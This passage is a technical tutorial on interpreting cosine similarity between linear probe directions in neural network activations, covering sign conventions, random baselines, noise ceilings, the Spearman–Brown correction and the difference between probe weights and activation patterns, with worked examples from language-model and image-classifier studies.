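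The simplest option is to take the absolute value of the cosine. This is right when the question is whether two directions lie along the same line and at least one has an arbitrary sign, as when comparing a principal component with a probe's weight vector. It is wrong for two probes with the same label coding, because 0.6 and −0.6 both become 0.6, which hides a reversed readout.

The absolute cosine also has a positive average when the directions have nothing to do with each other. The cosine of two random directions in *d* dimensions has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so its absolute value has a mean of about

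√(2 / (πd)).

The average absolute cosine between two random directions is 0.012 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.10 in 64. An average absolute cosine of 0.10 between directions in 64 reduced coordinates is therefore no evidence of overlap.

### Matching two sets of axes

Two sets of axes, such as the first eight principal components of two datasets, can differ in order as well as in sign. Comparing the third axis of one set with the third of the other can then give a low cosine even if both sets contain the same axes, up to sign. Researchers usually compute the absolute cosine between every axis in one set and every axis in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently. They then negate axes where necessary to make each pair's cosine positive.

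Pairing the most similar axes first doesn't always give the highest total similarity. Suppose axis A₁ has absolute cosines of 0.7 and 0.6 with B₁ and B₂, and A₂ has 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing A₁ with B₁ first leaves A₂ with B₂, for a total of 0.8, but pairing A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁ gives 1.1.

In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) used this matching to check whether the parts of a detector were stable. Their detectors tell real photographs from generated images using features from CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. One version reduced the features to eight numbers, then combined them into a score. They trained it several times from different random starting weights and matched the eight axes between runs. The mean absolute cosine was only 0.289, but the single direction that the axes produced together had a covariance-weighted cosine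 of 0.963 between runs. This version's AUROC was 0.915, against 0.921 for an ordinary linear probe.

The instability is expected. The score is *a*·(Bx), where the matrix B produces the eight numbers and *a* combines them, and many pairs of *a* and B give the same overall weight vector Bᵀ*a*. The labels determine the sign and direction of the overall vector but leave the individual axes largely free to rotate. Willi and colleagues therefore interpret only the overall direction. Matching can correct differences in order and sign, but not rotations. Because it uses the cosines to choose the best pairing, even unrelated axes score higher than the formula for random directions implies. Running the same matching on random axes gives a fairer baseline.

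### Errors that come from ignoring the sign

Unaligned signs do the most damage when cosines are averaged. If two comparisons of arbitrarily signed directions give 0.6 and −0.6, the mean is 0, which suggests no relation even though both pairs overlap considerably. If the signs do carry meaning, the mean is still misleading because it hides one agreement and one reversal. Listing the individual cosines avoids both mistakes.

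Averaging the directions themselves can be worse. Suppose ten estimates of one direction, each of length 1, have cosines of 0.9 with one another once their signs agree. Their average has a length of 0.95 and is a better estimate than any one of them. If five of the ten have the opposite sign, everything they share cancels, leaving only estimation noise with a length of about 0.1. Most code then rescales the average to length 1, which hides how short it was.

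Choosing a direction's sign on the evaluation data raises its measured performance. Reporting the better of the two orientations means reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which is never below 0.5. An uninformative direction then scores about 0.57 on average with 25 positive and 25 negative test examples, and about 0.52 with 200 of each. Burns and colleagues do something similar with accuracy, taking the higher value over the two ways of labelling the predictions on each test set. Most of their test sets had 400 questions, so an uninformative probe would gain only about 2 percentage points. The rule is more troubling when a probe is applied to a new dataset, because a probe that got every example backwards would be scored as transferring perfectly.

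### Reading a negative cosine

If two probes use the same coordinates and label coding, a negative cosine suggests that one ranks the other's examples the wrong way round. Ying and colleagues prove an exact version of this for the covariance-weighted cosine. Their reference is Fisher's direction on a target dataset with equally many positives and negatives. Multiplying this direction by the dataset's covariance gives a vector along δ, the difference of the class means. The weighted cosine of another probe *w* with the reference therefore has the same sign as w·δ, the average score of the positives minus that of the negatives. If the scores within each class are also Gaussian, the AUROC is below 0.5 when the weighted cosine is negative and above 0.5 when it is positive.

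The sign of the plain cosine can be misleading. On the two leaning clouds described earlier, a probe with weights (0.5, 1) has a plain cosine of −0.21 with Fisher's direction, but its AUROC is 0.69 and its covariance-weighted cosine is 0.38. A negative plain cosine is therefore evidence of a reversal only if the transfer AUROC is also clearly below 0.5. If the transfer AUROC is near 0.5, the probe ranks the target classes about as well as chance. If it is above 0.5, the negative cosine reflects differences in weights that don't reverse the ranking.

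In their work on truthfulness, Ying and colleagues found a reversal of this kind. They trained a probe on statements a model makes after a user asks it to pretend to be dishonest. The user expects falsehoods, so true statements count as lies. On ordinary true and false statements, this probe had an AUROC of about 0.28. Most of these test sets contained about 600 true and 600 false statements. At that size, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so chance can't explain the result. Putting 0.28 into the formulas from the later paper gives a covariance-weighted cosine of about −0.38.

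With its sign reversed, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.72. It probably learned in part to detect whether a statement was literally true, which its training labels had paired with lying. The reversal therefore reflects what the probe learned and doesn't show that the network represents lies in two opposite ways. Literal truth can't be the whole explanation, because a probe that had learned only that should have an AUROC near 0 on ordinary statements. Probes trained on ordinary statements should also do far worse than chance on the inverted dataset, but Ying and colleagues describe the probes' performance as close to chance, at about 0.55, both there and on lies told to please a user.

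Willi and colleagues report a stronger reversal between two detectors, both trained with generated images as the positive class. One detector, trained on recent, high-quality generated images, had an AUROC of 0.921 on those images and 0.094 on an older collection made mostly with an earlier type of image generator. The covariance-weighted cosine between detectors trained on the two collections was −0.207. The cosine need not correspond closely to the AUROCs, because it compares versions of the detectors that use a later, text-aligned representation in CLIP.

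A plausible cause of the reversal is that the detector associates polish with generated images. Among recent images, higher scores went with clean framing and technical polish, and lower scores with the rougher look of real photographs. Many of the older generated images are small and have visible flaws, so such a detector would rank them as real. The reversal may not have been equally strong for every generator, though. Average precision is another measure of ranking, and random scores give about 0.5 on balanced data. Its average over the generators in the older collection was 0.42, which is higher than a near-complete reversal on all of them would allow.

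## Judging the size of a cosine: chance and estimation noise

Even when two directions share coordinates and have meaningful signs, interpreting the size of their cosine requires two reference values. The chance baseline is the spread of cosines between unrelated directions, and the noise ceiling is the highest cosine to expect between two separate estimates of the same direction. For example, a cosine of 0.16 can be ten times what unrelated directions typically give, and it can also be the highest value that two probes for the same concept could reach with the available data.

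### Random directions

Suppose two vectors in *d* dimensions have length 1, and one is fixed while the other points in a random direction. Rotating the space doesn't change their cosine, so we can let the fixed vector be the first coordinate axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate, u₁, of the random vector. Its mean is 0 because u₁ and −u₁ are equally likely. The squares of all *d* coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average by symmetry, so the average of u₁² is 1/d and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d.

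The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions this is 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03. For two probes trained on the same 50 principal components it is 0.14, and the 95% range extends to about ±0.28. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations from zero in the first case and less than one in the second. Mapping the 50-component probes back to raw coordinates doesn't change their 95% range.

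Directions in a high-dimensional space are therefore nearly orthogonal by default. A 2024 workshop paper found that a language model's directions for nested categories, such as mammals within animals, are at right angles, as its theory predicts. The blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* argues that this result would be expected by default. It reran the analysis on five categories of unrelated words ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") and found the same right angles. Joy and sadness were also orthogonal, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The analysis first transforms the space with a covariance matrix, so the result for opposites may not hold for raw activations.

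### Baselines for trained probes

The formula 1/√d assumes that all directions are equally likely, but probes trained on activations favour some directions over others. Activations vary much more along some directions, and the sampling noise in a difference of means concentrates there too. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and tr Σ is the sum of their variances, the cosine between two such noise vectors has a standard deviation of about 1/√k, where

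k = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

counts the directions that effectively carry the variance. In a space of 8,192 dimensions with a *k* of 100, roughly the situation Ying and colleagues describe for their activations, the baseline rises from 0.011 to 0.10.

Shuffling the labels gives a more realistic baseline. The researcher reassigns one probe's training labels at random, trains it again in exactly the same way, computes its cosine with the other probe, and repeats this several hundred times. (If the data consist of matched pairs, the labels should change places only within pairs.) The share of shuffled cosines at least as large as the observed one is a p-value. For a difference of means, the shuffled cosines have a standard deviation of about

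√(vᵀΣv / tr Σ),

where *v* is the other probe's direction, scaled to length 1. This is the square root of the share of the total variance that lies along *v*. If that share is 4%, the standard deviation is 0.2, even in 4,096 dimensions.

A cosine larger than those from shuffled labels shows only that the labels are related to the activations, which a good AUROC on held-out data has already shown. To claim that two concepts are related, one should show that their cosine is larger than the cosine between either concept and unrelated properties that the network also represents. For a harmfulness probe, these control properties might be whether a request mentions a place or is phrased as a question, as long as neither correlates with harm in the data. The control probes should have the same number of examples and the same fitting method as the real ones, and a few dozen give a usable distribution.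 Tsatsos used 38 control directions in his comparison of base and distilled models, and we return to them with his transfer results.

Cosines between the directions of real concepts can be much larger than those between random vectors. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had two language models write roughly two million short stories in matched pairs, with one story expressing a concept and the other its opposite. They covered 1,036 concepts, such as warmth against coldness, and took the difference of mean activations as each concept's direction. In Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the 1,036 directions behave as if they occupied only 10.3 dimensions at layer 25. This is the same measure as *k* above, computed from the stacked unit vectors, and its inverse equals the average squared cosine over all pairs of vectors. A typical cosine between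 two of these concepts is therefore about √(1/10.3) = 0.31 in absolute size, or 20 times the random baseline.

Much of this comes from shared content. The largest common component accounts for 23.8% of the total and runs roughly from bad (exploitation, sabotage) to good (trust, collaboration). Scherbakov and colleagues chose concepts relevant to AI safety, many of them moral, so 0.31 would be too high a baseline for, say, unrelated grammatical properties.

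### Two noisy estimates of one direction

To calculate the noise ceiling, suppose that the activations in each class scatter around their mean with independent variance σ² in each of the *d* coordinates. The difference of means from *n* examples per class is δ + *e*, where δ is the true difference and *e* is noise. In each coordinate, each class mean has variance σ²/*n*, so *e* has variance 2σ²/*n*. The expected squared length of *e* is therefore 2*d*σ²/*n*. A second estimate from fresh examples is δ + *e*′, where the noise *e*′ is independent of *e*.

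The dot product of the two estimates is |δ|² on average, because every term that contains noise averages to zero. The squared length of each is |δ|² + 2dσ²/n on average. Their expected cosine is therefore about

|δ|² / (|δ|² + 2dσ²/n).

The table uses d = 4,096, σ = 1 and |δ| = 4. The AUROC assumes Gaussian activations.

| Examples per class | Cosine between two estimates | Cosine of each with the true direction | AUROC of each |
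|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.996 |

In every row, the two probes estimate the same direction. With 100 examples per class, the noise in each weight vector has a length of about 9, compared with 4 for δ, so the two vectors differ mostly in their noise. The probes still work because noise in the weights adds only random variation to the scores. For any weight vector of length 1, the scores within a class have a standard deviation of 1. Here the class means are 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.998 for the true direction.

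The cosine between an estimate and the true direction is the square root of the estimate's cosine with another estimate. So if a probe and its replica have a cosine of only 0.16, the probe's cosine with the true direction is 0.40.

When the classes are unequal, the noise term becomes dσ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), so adding examples to the larger class cannot remove the noise from the smaller one. For example, 50 positive examples and unlimited negative ones give the same cosine of 0.16 as 100 of each. Concept activation vectors are often affected, because they are the weight vectors of classifiers that separate a small set of examples of a concept from random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of such a vector falls in proportion to 1/*N* as the number *N* of random examples grows. The proof covers penalised logistic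 regression and the difference of means, and their experiments on images, text and tables agree with it. But they hold the concept examples fixed. Two people who collected different sets of 50 photographs of stripes would still get different vectors, however many random images they added.

### How well the formula fits real activations

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, checked this formula by simulation and on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Across six layers, |δ| was 33 to 61 times σ, far more than in the example above. Directions estimated from two halves of the data had cosines of 0.978 to 0.994 with each other, and the formula matched these cosines to within 0.0008 at every layer. With so little estimation noise, a cosine of 0.9 between two such harmfulness directions would point to a real difference. However, the harmful and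 harmless prompts came from different datasets, so differences in style and topic probably account for part of the separation.

The formula depends only on the total variance, so it can fit even when the noise differs between directions. Whatever the shape of the activation distribution, one can replace 2dσ² by the sum of the two classes' variances over all coordinates. The AUROC, however, depends on the variance along the probe, which the simple model can get badly wrong.

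For the typical concept, two directions that Scherbakov and colleagues extracted from separate sets of 8 stories per side had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. From those values, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories per side, which is exactly what they measured. The same values imply that |δ| is about 25 to 30 times σ. If the noise were spread evenly over all directions, a separation that large would give an AUROC of practically 1 from 8 stories, but the measured AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93. The noise is evidently concentrated in directions that matter for classification.

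### Measuring the ceiling

For real data, the researcher splits the dataset randomly in half, fits the probe on each half in the same way, and computes the cosine between the two directions. Related examples, such as matched pairs, paraphrases of one question, or several texts by one author, must stay in the same half. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits by patient. It then compares the cosine between its false-negative and false-positive directions with how well the two halves' estimates of each direction agree, rather than with 1.

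Each half has only half of the examples, so *r* underestimates the self-agreement for the full dataset. Doubling the examples halves the noise term in the formula, which changes *r* to 2r/(1 + r). This is the Spearman–Brown correction, and it raises a half-split cosine of 0.16 to 0.28. A single random split is noisy, so it is better to average over many. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes an estimator that applies the correction to each split, averages the results and replaces a negative average with zero.

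The spread over repeated splits gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Because the splits reuse the same examples, dividing the spread by the square root of the number of splits would make the uncertainty look far too small. Varshney uses twice the full spread as a margin when testing whether quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, moves the model's refusal direction. With 4-bit weights, the direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Half-splits of the 4-bit model agreed with each other at 0.980, with a spread of 0.005. The drop from 0.980 to 0.965 exceeds the margin of 0.010, so it counts as a real rotation. With 8-bit weights, the cosine with the original was 0.9999.

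This test is stricter than it looks because both models processed the same prompts. The two directions share most of their sampling noise, so an unchanged model would give a cosine of 1, not 0.98. A cross-model cosine above the half-split value therefore does not prove that the direction stayed the same.

Retraining with new random seeds measures only the variation that comes from the optimisation. Willi and colleagues refitted their linear image detector with five seeds and found a covariance-weighted cosine of 0.989 between refits. That rules out trouble with the optimisation, but it doesn't show how much the direction would change with a different sample of images. Ordinary penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, so a new seed changes nothing if the optimisation converges.

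Cross-validation folds share data, and shared data means shared noise. With five folds, the overlap between two training sets is three quarters. If N is the expected squared length of the noise, the expected cosine between two difference-of-means directions is

(|δ|² + 0.75N) / (|δ|² + N).

This is still 0.75 when there is no true difference between the classes. In the example with 100 training examples per class, it is 0.79, compared with 0.16 for separate samples. Brain-imaging studies face a similar bias when they correlate each participant's data with a group mean that includes that participant. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) notes that with *n* participants and only noise, this correlation approaches 1/√n, or 0.25 for 16 people.

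By this arithmetic, Mehrafarin and Konstas's 0.99 between folds for the difference of means corresponds to about 0.96 between separate samples, which is still very good. Their 0.82 and 0.84 for logistic regression would correspond to about 0.28 and 0.36 if the same arithmetic applied, which it does only roughly. Those values are close to the 0.25 that Wehner and Fritz found between toxicity probes trained on separate samples. A cosine of that size is compatible with ten noisy estimates of one direction. The next section explains why logistic-regression weights are so much less stable than differences of means.

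The bootstrap, which draws examples from the dataset with replacement and refits the probe, has a related defect. Every refit contains the noise of the original sample and adds as much again. In the example with 100 examples per class, two bootstrap refits have an expected cosine of 0.54, compared with 0.16 for probes fitted to independent samples. The bootstrap is better suited to putting an interval around the cosine between two different probes, but the extra noise also affects that interval. Resampling both datasets in this example gives cosines centred on about half the observed cosine, so an interval from their percentiles may not contain the observed value. A rough remedy is to centre the interval on the observed value and set its width from the standard deviation of the bootstrap cosines. The problem disappears when self-agreement is near 1.

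### Dividing by the ceiling

Noise lowers the cosine between two different concepts by the same mechanism. If the estimates of A and B have self-agreements r_A and r_B at their full sample sizes, and their errors are independent, then

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A r_B).

Dividing the observed cosine by the geometric mean √(r_A r_B) therefore estimates the cosine between the true directions. Charles Spearman published this correction for correlations in 1904. For example, if two probes have a cosine of 0.12 and each has a self-agreement (r_A and r_B) of 0.16, the corrected value is 0.75, and the two directions are close. If each has a self-agreement of 0.95, the corrected value is 0.13, and the directions are far apart.

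*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the second kind of argument to correlations. It measures how irrelevant context changes the accuracy of eight language models on each question. On one benchmark, every model's profile of changes had a self-agreement of at least 0.75, so noise could have reduced a true correlation between two models by at most a quarter. The near-zero correlations between models therefore reflect a real lack of common structure.

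The correction becomes unstable when self-agreement is close to zero. Suppose two probes have a cosine of 0.05 and each has a half-split agreement of 0.05, give or take 0.02. The corrected cosine is 0.53, but it would be 0.86 if both half-split agreements were 0.03, and 0.38 if both were 0.07. This range does not include the error in the observed cosine. For this reason, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) always reports the corrected value next to the raw one, and it treats a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions fail. When self-agreement is indistinguishable from the chance baseline, only more data can help.

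*Measured or Real?* (2026) lists the assumptions behind Spearman's formula, and the one that probe comparisons break most easily is that the two errors are independent. Researchers often subtract the same set of neutral texts from the texts for concept A and from those for concept B. The noise in the neutral mean then enters both directions. In the running example, with 100 texts in each set, two concepts whose true directions are exactly orthogonal would have an expected cosine of

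(dσ²/n) / (|δ|² + 2dσ²/n) = 41 / 98 = 0.42.

Two independent estimates of the same concept would have a cosine of only 0.16. Dividing by self-agreement cannot correct this error, because the error is in the numerator. Using separate neutral sets avoids it, as does estimating A on one half of the data and B on the other, then dividing by the half-sample self-agreements without the Spearman–Brown step.

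### From 0.163 to 0.943 among a thousand concepts

Scherbakov and colleagues had enough stories to compare how well two extractions of the same concept agree with how well a concept agrees with its nearest neighbour. The table lists their cosines in order. The rows for single concepts come from layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and those for concept families come from layer 21. The rows for one concept extracted twice give the median for each of three models.

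| What the cosine compares | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions | 0 ± 0.016 |
| Concepts in a randomly chosen set, mean | about 0.07 |
| Warmth–coldness and the other 1,035 concepts, median | 0.163 |
| Concepts in one family, such as honesty or caution, mean | 0.38 to 0.76 |
| One concept, two sets of 8 stories per side | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Warmth–coldness and care–harm | 0.850 |
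| Warmth–coldness and empathy–indifference | 0.943 |
| One concept, two sets of 500 stories per side | 0.994 to 0.995 |

The median cosine of 0.163 does not indicate a particular relation between warmth and another concept, because half of the other concepts in the collection have a higher cosine with warmth. A test against random vectors would still suggest a relation, since 0.163 is ten standard deviations above the random baseline. The median's sign also depends on the order in which the list names the two sides of each pair, which is mostly pleasant side first. Naming the sides in random order would bring the median close to zero without changing the size of any cosine.

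Two directions with a cosine as high as 0.943 can still differ by more than estimation noise. Scherbakov and colleagues built each concept's direction from two halves of 500 stories per side and corrected the self-agreement to the full sample. They compared each concept with its nearest neighbour across the halves, so that shared noise could not raise the cosine, and used the sine of the angle as the distance. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the distance expected from noise. For warmth and empathy, whose cosine is 0.943, the distance is 0.33, against about 0.08 expected from noise for a concept with typical self-agreement.

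With 8 stories per side, a cosine of 0.43 between two directions is as high as two estimates of the same concept usually get. With the full set of stories, the same cosine would be unremarkable between two different concepts in the honesty family. Cosine similarity could not distinguish warmth from empathy with only 8 stories per side.

The ceiling also helps identify differences that more data will not remove. Two models wrote the stories, each contributing 500 per side for every concept. Directions from the two models' stories had a median cosine of about 0.87, compared with 0.994 for directions from random halves of the same size, so sampling noise explains almost none of the angle of about 30° between the models' directions. Yet a direction from one model's stories classified the other's with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998.

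## Why two good probes of one concept can have different weights

Even with unlimited data, two accurate probes for the same concept can have nearly orthogonal weight vectors, because the weights also depend on variation in the activations that is unrelated to the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the problem for brain recordings, where researchers often took a classifier's largest weights to mark the places that respond to a task.

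### Reading a signal and describing it

Suppose one sensor records a brain signal *s* plus the heartbeat *d*, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves *s*, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large as the first's, although it records none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon who used such weights to decide which tissue to remove could cut in the wrong place.

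An uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the second has 0.04. The best weights are (1, 2), and the resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

The same thing can happen in a language model. One coordinate might rise with both the harmfulness and the formality of a request, and another with formality alone. A good harmfulness probe would then subtract the second coordinate from the first, although harmfulness does not affect the second.

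Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter because it extracts the signal while cancelling interference. The activation pattern is a separate vector that shows how much each coordinate changes with the signal. For the two sensors, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

### Pattern = covariance × weights

We can compute the pattern from the weights. Let the activations *x* have mean zero, let C be the covariance matrix of all of them, both classes together, and let s = w·x be the probe's score. We want a vector *a* for which

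x = a s + ε,

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with *s*. Multiply both sides by *s* and average over the examples. The term with ε averages to zero, which leaves *a* times the variance of *s* on the right. On the left is the average of x(x·w), which is Cw. So

a = C w / Var(s).

Haufe and colleagues prove that no other vector meets the condition. Each entry of *a* is the slope from regressing the corresponding coordinate on the score. The factor 1/Var(s) only changes the length, so the pattern has the same direction as the covariance matrix times the weight vector.

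For 4,096 coordinates there is no need to build the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, because Cw is the covariance of each coordinate with the score:

```
s = X @ w
a = ((X - X.mean(0)) * (s - s.mean())[:, None]).mean(0)
```

A pattern is a displacement, so it converts between coordinate systems as a difference of means does.

For a least-squares probe with two classes, the pattern is proportional to the difference of means. Least squares chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the average of (w·x + b − y)², where *y* is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. Setting the derivative to zero gives Cw = Cov(x, y). If a share *p* of the examples is positive, then

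Cov(x, y) = p μ₊ − p (p μ₊ + (1 − p) μ₋) = p(1 − p) δ,

where δ is the difference of means, as before. So Cw points along δ. Fisher's weights Σ⁻¹δ have the same direction as the least-squares weights and therefore the same pattern.

When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the equation Cw = p(1 − p)δ still holds on the training data, but it has infinitely many solutions, all with the same pattern. This is an extreme case of good probes with different weights, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

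For logistic regression without a penalty, the same step shows that the covariance of the activations with the predicted *probability* is exactly p(1 − p)δ. The pattern uses the score instead of the probability, so it is only approximately parallel to δ, and a penalty on the weights can make it less so.

### Same pattern, nearly orthogonal weights

Suppose two datasets are labelled for the same concept and have two activation coordinates, each with variance 1 within each class. In both, the concept raises the mean of the first coordinate by 1 and does not change the mean of the second, so δ = (1, 0). Within each class, the correlation between the coordinates is +0.9 in dataset A and −0.9 in dataset B. This could happen if the second coordinate tracked formality, and formal requests scored high on the first coordinate in one dataset and low in the other.

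Fisher's weights for dataset A are

Σ⁻¹δ = (1 / 0.19) × (1, −0.9),

and for dataset B they are (1 / 0.19) × (1, 0.9). Their cosine is

(1 − 0.81) / (1 + 0.81) = 0.10.

Probe A cancels the nuisance by subtracting the second coordinate, and probe B does so by adding it. Multiplying each weight vector by its own dataset's covariance gives (1, 0) both times, so the patterns are identical.

Here the cosine can be 0.10 even if the concept changes the activations in exactly the same way in both datasets. The difference between the probes is still real, because each probe's AUROC drops from 0.95 on its own dataset to 0.65 on the other.

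### Nearly identical weights, opposite patterns

The reverse can also happen. Suppose that the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01. The difference of means is (1, 0.1) in one dataset and (−1, 0.1) in the other. Dividing by the variances gives the Fisher weights (1, 10) and (−1, 10), with a cosine of

(−1 + 100) / (1 + 100) = 0.98.

The patterns are the differences of means themselves, and their cosine is

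(−1 + 0.01) / (1 + 0.01) = −0.98.

The difference between the classes has the same sign in both datasets on the second coordinate and opposite signs on the first. The classes lie one standard deviation apart on each coordinate, so the coordinates contribute equally to each probe's AUROC of 0.84. If we apply the first probe to the second dataset, the difference between the average scores of the two classes is 1 × (−1) + 10 × 0.1 = 0, and the AUROC is 0.5. So the probes are neither practically the same, as their weights suggest, nor opposites, as their patterns suggest.

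Weights are large where the activations vary little, so the second coordinate mostly determines the cosine between the weights. Mean differences are often large where the activations vary a lot, so the first coordinate mostly determines the cosine between the patterns.

### How the penalty moves both vectors

These examples used Fisher's direction, which doesn't penalize large weights. Ridge regression is least squares with such a penalty. Its weights are proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The table applies ridge regression to the first example, with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

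| Penalty λ | Cosine between the two weight vectors | Cosine between the two patterns | AUROC on own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

As the penalty grows, the weight vectors converge and the patterns separate, even though the data stay the same. With a very strong penalty, the probe becomes the difference of means, so its weights are (1, 0) in both datasets. This probe no longer cancels the nuisance, so its score varies with the nuisance. The second coordinate does too, so it appears in the pattern with a positive sign in dataset A and a negative one in dataset B.

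Haufe and colleagues also derive this limit, in which the pattern of a strongly penalised Fisher probe is the difference of means multiplied by the covariance. They advise considering a pattern only together with its probe's accuracy, because a probe that extracts the signal badly leaves noise in its pattern.

This is another reason to fit both probes with the same penalty. Choosing the penalty separately for each dataset by cross-validation can give the probes different penalties. Someone who wants to describe how the activations differ between two classes can avoid the issue by computing the difference of the class means.

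### Simulated signals and real brain recordings

Haufe and colleagues tested how well the two vectors recover a known signal. They simulated recordings from 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and fitted logistic regression with three penalty settings, including no penalty.

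The patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true layout of the signal. The weights' correlations were 0.44 without a penalty, and 0.65 and 0.76 with the two penalties. All the weight vectors were large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. This happened consistently across simulated datasets, so a significance test would have confirmed the false finding of signal there. Computing each channel's covariance with the label worked as well as the patterns, as the derivation above predicts.

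In a simulation the researcher sets the correct answer, but brain recordings from a resting person can be checked against physics. Electrical activity from one place in the brain spreads across the scalp in a known way, so a correct description of a single source should match that spread. For the five strongest components of a common resting rhythm, the patterns, which show how strongly each component appears at each sensor, had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the best-fitting single source. The filters, which are the weights used to extract the components, had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

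### A hundred and fifty probes in language models

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the gap in language models, using probes trained on activations from a model's written-out reasoning. They labeled each activation by copying it into a second run of the same question, in which the model had to answer immediately, and checking whether the answer was right. They trained one probe for each of 25 reasoning tasks at each of three late layers in two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for a total of 150 probes.

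Each probe was a logistic regression on standardised activations, trained on equal numbers of examples from each class, with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The pattern was the probe's weights, mapped back to raw coordinates and multiplied by the covariance of its own training activations. The difference of means was computed from the same activations.

| Median cosine | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
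|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern of one probe | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights, least similar pair of five refits | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of five refits | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes work fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen on questions they were not trained on. Yet the typical weight vector is 73° to 77° away from its own pattern. Angles this large need no special explanation. The cosine between *w* and Cw is always positive, because w·Cw is the variance of the score, but it can be very small. If the largest variance along any direction is κ times the smallest, the cosine can fall to

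2√κ / (1 + κ),

which is 0.20 for a ratio of 100 and 0.02 for a ratio of 10,000. The two vectors point the same way only if *w* is itself a direction like a principal component, which the covariance stretches without turning.

For a least-squares probe, the cosine between the pattern and the difference of means would be exactly 1, so the observed 0.99 shows only that using logistic regression with a penalty changed this cosine little. For the same reason, the stability of the patterns is not a separate finding from the stability of the differences of means.

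The weights are less stable than the pattern because Fisher's fit divides the difference of means by the variance along each direction. Where the activations have variance *v*, the sampling error in the difference of means is proportional to √v, so the error in the weights is proportional to 1/√v. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, its difference of means has a tenth of the error, but its weights have ten times as much. Language-model activations have thousands of low-variance directions, and an unpenalised fit inflates the weights most along these. Multiplying the weights by the covariance to get the pattern shrinks the errors again.

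Weights can also differ because the noise in the data differs. When Haufe and colleagues varied the noise between their simulated datasets, the weights changed but the patterns hardly did. They say they often see the same in real recordings, even from one person in one session.

### Concepts inserted into images

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) approximated the true direction of a concept in a real network by inserting concepts into images. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single part, such as the beak or wings. They trained image classifiers on each collection.

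In one study, researchers could make the same image with and without the concept, so they took the difference between the two activations as the true direction for that image. They compared it with the weights of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin, and with the pattern, which for two classes is the difference between their mean activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and for all three image collections, the pattern had a higher average cosine with the true direction. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before training brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer.

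This test somewhat favours the pattern, because the average of many such paired differences is itself a difference of means. More independent evidence comes from two uses of the directions. The first is a sensitivity test. It computes the dot product of the concept's direction with the gradient of the classifier's output (the direction in activation space that raises the output fastest), then measures the share of images containing the concept for which the result is positive. A share near one half indicates that the classifier ignores the concept.

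Only one part identified each cartoon species, so the classifiers had to use it. In two networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the patterns gave the most extreme score possible, while the weights gave less extreme scores. In a third, ResNet18, both did equally well.

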